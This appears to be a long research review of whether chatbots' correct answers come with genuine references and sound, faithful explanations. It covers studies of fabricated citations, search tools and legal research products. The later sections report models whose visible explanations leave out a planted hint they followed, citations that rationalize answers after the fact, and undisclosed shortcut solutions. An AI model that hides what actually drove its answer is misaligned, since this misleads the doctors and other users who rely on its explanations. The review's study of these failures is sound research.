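| 90% correct, 55% genuine | 60% correct, 55% genuine | 55% | 55% | 1.0 |
| 90% correct, 30% genuine | 60% correct, 80% genuine | 50% | 70% | 0.4 |

We should therefore expect a strong association when a test mixes very familiar and very obscure subjects and the model does badly on both answers and references for the obscure ones. The association can remain even when accuracy is high. In the third row, the model gets 97% of all questions right, but the odds ratio is still 2 because its few mistakes are mostly on obscure topics. A study would need a great many questions to detect this, since only 3 in 100 answers are wrong.

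The association between accurate answers and genuine references should be weak when a model's mistakes have little to do with how familiar the subject is. A model may misread a question about a common disease or get a calculation wrong, and still cite a well-known paper on the subject. The association should also be weak when the model invents nearly all its references, as ChatGPT did in the crop study, or almost none. It can reverse, as in the last row, if the model answers best on the subjects where its references are worst. The pharmacology results in the gum disease examination may be an example.

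The example's odds ratio of 2.25 lies within the interval for the orthopaedic examination but above the interval for GPT-5's answers to the whole gum disease examination. Familiarity could therefore account for the orthopaedic association, although that study's measure covered both whether references existed and whether they supported the claims.

Accuracy and genuine references may also be connected more directly. A model that recalls the trial that settled a question can take both its answer and its reference from that trial. A model that has made a false claim will find few real papers to support it, so it may invent one when asked for evidence, as in Alkaissi and McFarlane's test. Researchers could test for this connection by comparing right and wrong answers on subjects with similar amounts of published work. If right answers still came with genuine references more often, familiarity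 with the subject would not be the whole explanation.

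## Does giving a model search make its references as reliable as its answers?

A model that can search can copy a paper's title or web address from its search results instead of recalling it word by word. Systems with search usually invent fewer references than models answering from memory. But many of the real pages they cite do not support the statements beside them, and some of those statements are correct.

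### Search first or answer first?

A system can search first and write its answer from the documents it finds, or write the answer first and then look for documents to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) also describes a mixture, in which the model reads documents before it answers but a separate search supplies the citations.

When a model answers before searching, it writes from memory, so its answer can be right whatever the search finds. The search may return a page that resembles the answer without supporting it. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany. A system that only matches words might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it mentions Berlin, even though the document doesn't support the answer.

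Searching first makes the cited document more likely to match the answer but doesn't guarantee it. The model can still answer from what it learned in training and cite whichever document comes closest.

Users of commercial tools often can't tell which order a tool follows. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a legal research tool, adds citations after writing. The tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which could happen if a filter removed citations to overruled cases but left the text in place. One such answer, about when a court of equity can also decide legal issues, stated an exception from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled. The decision appeared only in the search results below the answer, so a lawyer would have had no citation to check beside the sentence that relied on it.

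### Do the references exist?

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to 100 research questions. Eight of the systems were chat models with search, and two were research agents, which search many times and then write a long report. The researchers counted an address as fabricated if the link was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page.

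| System | Addresses checked | Dead links | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
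| Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

These rates can be too low or too high. An invented address counts as real if the website redirects it to a working page, and a real page counts as fabricated if it has disappeared and the archive never copied it. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but the second kind of error inflates them.

The four GPT models gave about 109 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of those pages. Real pages disappear, so a system that copies addresses from search results should sometimes cite one that used to exist. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent pointed to pages that had once existed. The GPT models may therefore have generated some addresses instead of copying them, although Rao and colleagues could not see inside the systems to confirm this.

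Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents fabricate a larger share of their web addresses than chat models with search (10.7% against 4.8%), but this result reflects one product more than research agents in general. Google's agent produced about 1,500 of the two agents' 1,650 fabricated addresses, while OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight chat models. Google's agent cited an average of 113 addresses per report, about 15 of them fabricated. Its reports also had one of the top scores for overall quality, so a highly rated report can contain many fabricated addresses.

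Rao and colleagues ran a second test on experts' questions from 32 fields. They report how many links were dead, but not how many of those were fabricated. The rate of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, found an even wider range among nine chatbots. On 20 August 2025, they asked each one six questions that patients might have about general surgery, first without mentioning references and then asking for them. They counted irrelevant and invented references together, so the table combines both as failed references.

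| Chatbot | Gave references without a request | Failed references, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | No | 34% |
| DeepSeek DeepThink | No | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 10% |
| ChatGPT-5 | No | 2% |
| ChatGPT-5 Think, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Perplexity Research and Perplexity Search | Yes | 0% |

Grok 3's rate comes from only about 29 references. Still, the four chatbots with failed references were the only ones that gave no references until asked. Sidhu and colleagues do not report which chatbots were searching the web, but search would explain this pattern. A chatbot that has just searched can list the pages it found, while one answering from memory has to generate references when asked.

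The chatbots with the fewest failed references didn't always cite the best sources. Three clinicians rated the quality of each source from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-5 had the lowest average, 2.39, and cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. Grok 3's genuine references averaged 4.28.

For *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, librarians asked six tools for articles on two medical topics, then repeatedly asked for more. After removing duplicates, Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) could not find 81% of ChatGPT's references, 73% of Copilot's, 72% of Gemini's, 40% of Claude's and 7% of Perplexity's. They found all of OpenEvidence's. The paper appeared in October 2026, but they ran the tests in August and September 2024, mostly on free versions, so the percentages describe older products.

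Some tools gave a higher share of fake references when the librarians asked for additional articles. On the topic of teach-back, a method in which patients repeat instructions in their own words, all 30 references in Copilot's first replies were real, but 44 of the 90 in its later replies were fake. Gemini's fake references rose from 3 of 19 to 54 of 85. The tools may have used up the articles they had found and continued from memory, although Ettien and colleagues did not test this.

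Simple PubMed searches returned only real articles, but many were off topic. A reader would have had to check 3.3 PubMed results to find one relevant article, compared with 1.1 references from Perplexity and 6.2 from ChatGPT, counting the invented ones. However, most of the AI tools gave different librarians largely different articles for the same request, so a researcher could not expect to reproduce a search.

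### Do the references support the answer?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built SourceCheckup, an automatic checker of whether cited pages support medical statements. They had GPT-4 write 1,200 questions from pages on two medical websites and a Reddit forum, and put the questions to five systems in January 2024. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every page cited in the answer. A statement counted as supported if at least one of those pages backed it. On a sample of 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time.

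Only 40% to 70% of the web addresses from the four systems without search led to a working page. GPT-4 with Bing search didn't have this problem, but the pages it cited didn't support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

The unsupported statements seem to have been concentrated in certain answers. Answers in another sample from the study contained about 4.6 statements each. If each statement had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only about 19% of answers that long would be fully supported, but slightly more than half were. Some searches probably found pages that covered the whole answer, and others found little of use.

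Wu and colleagues did not check whether the statements were true, so an unsupported statement may be correct and a supported one may repeat an error from the cited page. Their results show how often a model with search makes statements that its references don't support, but not whether this happens more often when the answer is wrong.

Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools between March and May 2024. They marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checked whether the sources cited in correct answers supported the main claims. In the table, "incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers that left key claims without a citation. "Hallucinated" covers wrong answers and correct answers with sources that did not support them.

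| Tool | Correct and supported | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its responses when answering from memory, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) in LLRX, an online journal about law and technology.

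We can't calculate an odds ratio from this study, because Magesh and colleagues did not check the sources given with wrong answers. We also can't tell from these percentages what share of correct answers had supporting sources. It could be anywhere from 65% to 100% for Lexis+ AI and from 42% to 100% for Westlaw. The lower figures apply if all the incomplete and hallucinated responses were correct answers with missing or unsuitable sources, and 100% applies if none were.

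These tools have changed since 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the results to current versions. But it notes that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, another Westlaw AI tool. The brief was apparently prepared after August 2025.

Rao and colleagues quote results from two tests of research agents that also score answers and citations separately. In DeepResearch Bench (2025), citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% across systems. In DRACO (2026), factual accuracy and citation quality were the agents' two weakest areas, and the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Low scores in both areas don't show that the same answers had both kinds of error.

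### How search can connect answers and references

With retrieval, one failed search can spoil both the answer and its reference. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Such failures would make correct answers more likely than wrong ones to have supporting references.

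A system can also find the right document and misstate its contents. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, although the court had decided the opposite. A reader who checked only that the case exists and concerns the right subject would have accepted a wrong answer.

Magesh and colleagues classified the causes of the hallucinated responses. A response could have more than one cause.

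| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, for example because it came from the wrong jurisdiction | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Lexis+ AI's errors came mostly from finding or choosing the wrong sources, while Westlaw's came mostly from misreading sources. Checking that references are real and on the right subject would therefore probably catch more of Lexis+ AI's mistakes than Westlaw's.

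Search improves answers most when it finds documents that contain the answer. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) put 62 questions about cancer to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Without search, about 40% of the answers contained false or potentially harmful information. When GPT-4 could search a cancer website run by Japan's National Cancer Center, it answered 22 of the 31 questions the site covered, with no such errors. It declined all 31 questions the site did not cover.

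With Google search, GPT-4 answered 16 of those 31 uncovered questions. Nishisako and colleagues report an error rate of 19%, but this includes the 15 questions GPT-4 declined. Six of its 16 answers (38%) contained errors, as did 11 of GPT-3.5's 22 answers (50%). On these questions, the answers based on Google results were about as unreliable as the answers from memory to all 62 questions. The study did not score references.

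A model with a strong memory can also answer correctly when its search fails. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the search finds a document with the answer for 70, and the system always cites it. A model with a weak memory and a model with a strong memory both answer 90% of those 70 questions correctly. Of the remaining 30, the model with the weak memory answers half correctly, and the model with the strong memory answers 90%.

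| | Weak memory | Strong memory |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, cites a document with the answer | 63 | 63 |
| Correct, cites no such document | 15 | 27 |
| Wrong, cites a document with the answer | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong, cites no such document | 15 | 3 |
| Share of correct answers that cite such a document | 81% | 70% |
| Share of wrong answers that cite such a document | 32% | 70% |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 1 |

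The model with the strong memory answers more questions correctly (90 against 78), but its references are no better because both models use the same search. A good reference is a useful sign that the first model's answer is correct, but not that the second model's is. Improving a model without improving its search can therefore widen the gap in reliability between its answers and its references.

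Google's Bard, whose references rarely contained the answer in the disease study by Zhu and colleagues, may be an example.

### Did the cited document produce the answer?

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, and the document supports the statement and influenced what the model wrote. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to fit.

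Wallat and colleagues looked for this in Command R+, a model that Cohere designed for retrieval. The model answered real users' questions using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin" in an answer about the biggest penguin, and added it to the end of a different passage. They then asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't show which penguin is biggest, so the model should not cite the altered passage for it.

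The model repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of the new answers. The table shows how often it then cited the altered passage.

| Passage with the added phrase | Cited by the model |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% (116 of 936) |
| Relevant passage that it had not cited before | 57% |
| Passage that it had cited for something else | 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. But that figure is the share of relevant passages that the model cited after the researchers had added a phrase to them, so it doesn't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model might also have cited some of these passages on a second attempt without the added phrase, and the experiment has no comparison to rule this out. The result for random passages is harder to explain away, but the model cited a much smaller share of them.

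The experiment also does not show that the answers came from memory. The passage the model first cited was usually still available, so the model could have taken the answer from there and then cited the altered passage because it contained the same words. A more direct test, which Wallat and colleagues suggest but did not run, is to change the relevant fact in the cited document. If the model gives the same answer and still cites that document, the answer probably did not come from it.

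If a reader only wants to know whether a claim is true, it is enough that the cited source supports it. A lawyer can confirm what a court decided by reading the cited judgment, even if the model drew the rule from its training data and not from the judgment.

Faithfulness matters when people expect the system to follow its documents. If a hospital replaces the drug-dose guideline in its database, a model that answers from memory could keep recommending the old dose while citing the new guideline. A check made before the change would have found nothing wrong, because the remembered dose matched the old guideline.

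When the evidence is mixed, a model that looks for documents to fit its answer may also pass over those that contradict it. If it cites a trial in which its recommended treatment worked, a doctor can confirm that the trial supports the recommendation but would need a separate search to find the trials in which the treatment failed.

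## Does a correct answer mean the explanation behind it is sound?

Chat models usually explain their answers, and a reader can follow an explanation without looking anything up. On the orthopaedic examination, GPT-5 gave good explanations for nearly all of its correct answers, even when the reference failed. Models have done worse at explaining their correct answers to questions about medical images and to very hard science problems. Even a good explanation may not show what led the model to its answer.

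### Three ways an explanation can fail

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot which test to order for a patient with a swollen, painful calf after a long flight. The chatbot correctly recommends an ultrasound to check for a clot in a deep vein.

Its explanation could contain a false statement, for example that the scan works by detecting calcium in the clot. (In fact, the operator presses on the vein, and a vein with a clot in it doesn't collapse.)

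The explanation could also have a gap in its argument. "The leg is painful, so the patient needs an ultrasound" does not justify the scan, because many painful legs don't need one.

Finally, the explanation could be true and logical but unfaithful, meaning it doesn't describe how the model reached the answer. If the doctor mentioned suspecting a clot, the model may have followed that suggestion and then written a textbook justification.

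A knowledgeable reader can find false statements and gaps in an explanation by reading it carefully. But if the explanation is sound, reading it can't show whether the model actually used that reasoning, because the text would look the same either way. To find out, researchers have to change the question and see what happens to the answer and the explanation.

### Explanations of orthopaedic answers

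Singh and Chandrasekhar scored GPT-5's explanations for the 44 correct answers in their sample. An explanation scored 2 if it was clear and agreed with the official one, 1 if it partly agreed, and 0 if it was missing or irrelevant. Forty-two scored 2, one scored 1 and one scored 0. The references failed for 7 of the 44 answers, so at least five of those seven answers had explanations that scored 2.

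With only two weak explanations and seven failed references, the difference could be due to chance. An exact test on the 44 answers gives a p-value between 0.06 and 0.18, depending on how many answers had both problems.

The scoring was also lenient. GPT-5 wrote only brief explanations, and a three-point scale makes it hard to penalise a small false detail. One reviewer did all the scoring, as with the references.

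The study can't show whether correct answers had better explanations than wrong ones, because Singh and Chandrasekhar did not score the explanations of wrong answers. The reviewer read those explanations and found many incomplete or inconsistent with the official ones. But an argument for the wrong option could hardly agree with the official argument for the right one, so scoring explanations against the official ones would favour correct answers almost automatically.

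Singh and Chandrasekhar also point out that good explanations of correct answers are little help to someone who doesn't know whether the answer is correct. That person would need to know how often wrong answers also come with convincing explanations.

### Explanations of medical images

An older study, *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, found many more flaws. In October 2023 and March 2024, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could interpret images. They asked it to describe each image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step to an answer. For each question, a physician from the relevant specialty checked all three parts against the journal's own explanation.

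GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for the physicians when they could not look anything up. But 35.5% of its correct answers had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the correct eye condition but gave no sound reason to rule out a similar one.

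Wrong answers had worse explanations in at least one respect, their medical knowledge. It was flawed in between 11.6% and 13.0% of all answers and 9% of the correct ones, so by our calculation it was flawed in roughly a quarter to a third of the wrong ones. However, the physicians knew the right answers when they graded the explanations, and may have been stricter when GPT-4V was wrong.

Finding flaws also takes expertise. Physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly tended to find more flaws in GPT-4V's explanations, although the specialties they graded may also have differed in difficulty. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten members of the public rated three newer chatbots' replies to 30 health questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the chatbots, while the public rated all three about equally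 well.

The results for GPT-4V and GPT-5 are closer if we leave out the image descriptions. GPT-4V's knowledge or reasoning was flawed in 12% to 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often both were flawed together. Only 2 of GPT-5's 44 orthopaedic explanations (5%) fell short of the top score, but the sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as about 15%. Seventeen of those 44 answers were to questions with images. The prompt didn't ask GPT-5 to describe the images, so it could have misread one without its explanation showing it.

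Newer models still misread images. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes models that chose the right answer but invented a description of an image they had never received. In *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), researchers split models' explanations into steps and had GPT-5 assess each one. Misread images caused 69% of the errors in steps critical to the diagnosis. Errors in reasoning and medical knowledge were more prominent when the final answer was wrong, which fits the GPT-4V results.

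Two correct answers can also have explanations of different quality. *MedGuideX* (2026) presents a small model trained on clinical guidelines. Two physicians compared its explanations with GPT-5's, without knowing which model had written which, on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. According to the paper, the physicians could see that the guideline training had improved the reasoning, which a count of correct diagnoses would not have shown.

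### Right answers reached by shortcuts

In science and mathematics, a model can reach the right answer without working it out. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions that replaced the step a problem was meant to test with a guess, a search or a remembered result.

In one problem, the model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It remembered thallium sulphate and checked that it fitted, but never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it reached the right answer without ruling them out. In another problem, it had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck analysing the forces, recalled that the answer was a parabola and added a two-line justification.

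Ren and colleagues used three sets of problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The easy set came from textbooks and simple tests, the medium set from competitions and similar sources, and the hard set from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Eleven models produced 3,528 solutions to the medium and hard problems.

Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions as shortcuts or proper derivations. Ren and colleagues used some of these labels to build a detector. In it, three language models vote on each solution without seeing the correct answer, and no model votes on its own solutions.

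The detector found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to the easy problems, 28.3% of those to the medium ones and 37.4% of those to the hard ones. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Among correct answers to the medium and hard problems, the share with shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model.

Ren and colleagues do not report the rate among wrong answers, but it can be calculated from their other figures. The table shows six of the eleven models.

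| Model | Answer accuracy | Correct answers with a shortcut | Wrong answers with a shortcut (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 62% |

For six of the eleven models, including Kimi K3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the shortcut rates for correct and wrong answers are within three percentage points of each other. A correct answer from one of these models is therefore almost no evidence of whether it took a shortcut. For the other five, shortcuts were clearly more common with wrong answers. This comparison covers only shortcuts, not the overall quality of the solutions, because a wrong answer without a shortcut usually has some other error.

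Difficulty matters because a model can usually carry out the proper method on an easy problem. On a hard problem it may not be able to, but it can still guess an answer and check whether it fits. The form of the answer seems to matter too. The detector found shortcuts in 42% of solutions to the mathematics problems in Humanity's Last Exam, but in only 16% of solutions to PHYBench, a difficult set of physics problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas.

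Part of the rise with difficulty comes from the choice of models, since only leading models were given the easy problems. The rates still rose steeply when only the strongest version from each developer was counted, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

The detector missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they accepted. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. When they corrected an earlier version of the detector for both kinds of error, the estimated rates for the three strongest models rose in every subject. However, only one expert labelled each solution, and some cases were matters of judgement.

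An explanation can be sound even when it relies on a shortcut. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But every whole number has only one set of prime factors, so a matching product proves that the answer is right, even though the search is poor evidence of mathematical skill.

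Ren and colleagues also ran an automatic checker that looks for mistakes in single steps. It found at least one faulty step in 85% of 109 correct solutions that used shortcuts, and in 53% of 117 correct solutions that did not. The checker can be wrong, but the 53% figure suggests that small mistakes are common even when a model uses a proper method and gets the right answer. The checker found no faulty step in the other 15% of the shortcut solutions, so checking each statement separately would have missed the shortcut in those.

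In another experiment, Ren and colleagues told three leading models not to take shortcuts and let them decline problems they could not solve rigorously. With the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of problems and their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing correct answers that relied on shortcuts.

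### Explanations that leave out a hint

Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues did this with 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing examination. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is A", which was true in one version and false in another. They asked each model for two to four sentences of reasoning and then an answer.

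| Result per 100 questions | Claude 4.1 Opus | ChatGPT-5 | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 89 | 91 | 87 |
| Correct with a true hint | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Explanations that mentioned the true hint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Followed a false hint | 80 | 74 | 85 |
| Explanations that mentioned the false hint | 51 | 0 | 0 |

With a true hint, the models answered 299 of 300 questions correctly, and none of the explanations mentioned the hint. Some of those explanations may still be faithful. The models got 267 answers right without any hint, so in most cases the hint may have made no difference.

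The most informative cases are the 33 answers that changed from wrong to right. The hint probably decided most of them, yet the explanations contained only medical reasons. A doctor reading them could not have known that the model got the question wrong without the hint. Afolabi and colleagues searched for mentions of the hint with a list of phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones.

Claude mentioned about half of the false hints but none of the true ones. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A true hint may go unmentioned because the usual argument already justifies the right answer. A false hint conflicts with what the model has learned, so there is a conflict to explain.

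Some models produce "thinking" text before the answer that the user sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which twelve such models had followed a false hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the visible answer, a share that ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. In another 11.8%, such words appeared in neither.

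These figures are rough because the keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which a long text can easily contain by chance. They also come only from wrong answers. Still, a visible explanation can evidently leave out something the model had just written about.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer, because the hint may work by changing the reasoning. In one of its examples, a hint led a model to treat an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear. The model stated this reasoning openly, and a reader could have seen that it was strained. A hint toward the correct answer doesn't require strained reasoning, so the explanation for a correct answer is less likely to contain such a clue.

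Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether a model's answer depended on the facts it cited. They removed the part of the question quoted in one step of the explanation and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They take this as a sign that the explanations were unfaithful, but exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who relied on all of them might also give the same answer after losing one.

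An unfaithful explanation is a particular problem for someone who wants an independent opinion. In the tests with false hints, accuracy fell to between 13% and 26%. If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis, the model may likewise repeat it with plausible reasons, and the doctor may mistake this for confirmation.

### Why explanations may hold up better than references

Once a model has an answer, it can construct an explanation from general knowledge. The reasons for operating on a particular fracture, for example, follow from anatomy, blood supply and the usual course of healing. A model can combine these facts in many ways, and a reviewer will accept any that makes sense, but a reference has to match one existing record.

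If this is the reason, explanations should be weaker where they also have to match something specific. GPT-4V's results fit this. Among its correct answers, flaws were three times as common in the image descriptions as in the medical knowledge. It could express the same textbook knowledge in many ways, but its description had to match the particular image. Hard science problems also leave less freedom because few lines of argument lead to the result, and a model that can't find one may guess.

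Naboulsi notes that a shortcut can still produce something correct, while a fabricated reference points to nothing. A reader who checks only the final answer can therefore mistake an explanation built around a shortcut for a sound one.

Nobody has tested this account directly. The orthopaedic study comes closest because it graded explanations and references for the same answers, but its count of failed references doesn't show how often a good explanation came with an invented source.

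## What other signs show whether a reference is genuine?

A correct answer is a weak sign of a good reference. Across the whole orthopaedic examination, an estimated 86% of answers with a supporting reference were correct, compared with 53% of those with a failed one. Correctness therefore distinguishes good references from bad ones with an AUC of about 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the gum disease examination, the AUC would be close to 0.5. Correctness is also hard to use as a sign, because people who ask a chatbot a question seldom know the right answer already.

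### Agreement and repetition

One alternative is to ask several models the same question and keep the references that more than one gives. Naser tested this by counting how many of his ten models gave each title.

| Models that gave the title | Titles that matched a real paper |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 87.4% |
| Three | 91.8% |
| Four | 92.1% |
| Five or more | 97% |

Of all titles given by at least three models, 95.6% matched a real paper. Repetition within one model gave a similar result. Naser put each request to each model three times, and 88.9% of the titles that a model gave at least twice matched a real paper, compared with 28.6% of those it gave once.

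Checking whether a title recurs across runs works because a real paper has one title, which any model that has learned it can reproduce, while an invented title can take many forms. Suppose that in each run a model has a 60% chance of recalling a famous paper, a 10% chance of recalling a little-known one, and a 1% chance of producing a particular invented title. If we keep only titles that appear in at least two of three runs, we keep the famous paper 65% of the time and the invented title about 0.03% of the time. But we keep the little-known paper less than 3% of the time.

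The filter therefore discards many genuine works. About one in six titles that only one model gave were real, as were more than one in four that appeared in only one run. Requiring three models to agree also discards the titles that two models gave, most of which were real. The discarded works are probably mostly less famous papers, which the models already cite less often. The typical real paper they cited had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while Naser puts the typical figure in these fields at 50 to 100.

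Naser calculates a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting a single model by comparing 95.6% with 16.5%, the rate for titles that only one model gave. The improvement is much smaller when measured against all the references in his study, 58% of which matched a real paper. For GPT-5-mini, the figure was 89% without any filter. The 16.5% also understates how many of the single-model references are real, because a real paper with a garbled title can fail the match and look like a title that no other model gave.

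Part of the agreement may come from the study's design. In some requests, Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers and told them to choose five. Models that choose from the same list will often agree, presumably on real papers. His totals seem to include these choices, because only 41.7% of references failed to match overall, compared with 74.1% of references to recent work and 55.0% of references to foundational work when he asked for papers from memory. He does not say whether the agreement analysis also includes the choices from lists.

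Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, found a similar pattern when they repeatedly asked 13 models for computer science references and scored how consistently each reference recurred. The average score reached 0.58 for valid references in the most consistent model, but never exceeded 0.23 for invalid ones. The references that recurred most were famous papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a widely used image-analysis network.

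Both filters require at least three requests. Repetition needs only one model, while agreement needs several, preferably from different developers. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more titles than most pairs of models, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. Naser used ten models. Someone with only three would need all of them to agree, and would keep fewer references.

Agreement between models can also make an error look correct if people have copied it from one another. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cited a 2020 paper on AugMix, a method for training image classifiers, under the same wrong title. Google Scholar lists 220 citations under that title. Models trained on such papers could all repeat the mistake.

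### The wording of the reference

Naser also trained a classifier to recognise unmatched references from their text alone. It scored an AUC of 0.876. When he tested it on models whose references it had not seen in training, its average AUC fell to 0.834, with scores ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

The most useful clues were in the author lists. Unmatched references named slightly fewer authors than matched ones (1.81 on average, compared with 2.07) and used "et al." much less often (5% compared with 22%). These differences are too small for a person to judge a single reference by, since most real references also lacked "et al." The classifier takes very little computation to run, so Naser suggests using it to pick out suspicious references before a slower check.

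### Stated confidence

A chatbot can also state how confident it is. Dhaimade and Henderson asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to give their confidence as a percentage with each answer on gum disease. Their table shows a clear link between confidence and accuracy only for GPT-5 with one question at a time, although they write that confidence predicted accuracy for every model. In that one case, each extra percentage point multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.127 (95% confidence interval 1.051 to 1.208), so ten points multiplied them by about 3.3. The odds ratios were 1.013 for GPT-5 with the whole examination and 1.020 for Claude, and both intervals included 1.

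Even GPT-5's ratings were rarely enough to identify a wrong answer. When Dhaimade and Henderson used their regression to sort answers into right and wrong, it classed nearly all of them as right and identified at most 1.9% of the wrong ones. For GPT-5 with single questions, it identified one wrong answer out of 52. A stricter cut-off would identify more wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

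These ratings describe the answer, and Dhaimade and Henderson did not ask for a separate rating of the reference. A signal that predicts correct answers is a weak predictor of genuine references if correct answers and genuine references are only loosely related. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when confident and 70% otherwise, and that 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones have genuine references. If confidence has no other connection to the references, 69% of the confident answers and 64% of the others will have genuine ones, a gap of 5 points compared with 25 for accuracy. The gap could be even smaller in the gum disease study, where valid citations had no clear association with correct answers.

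### Questions about the reference and signals inside the model

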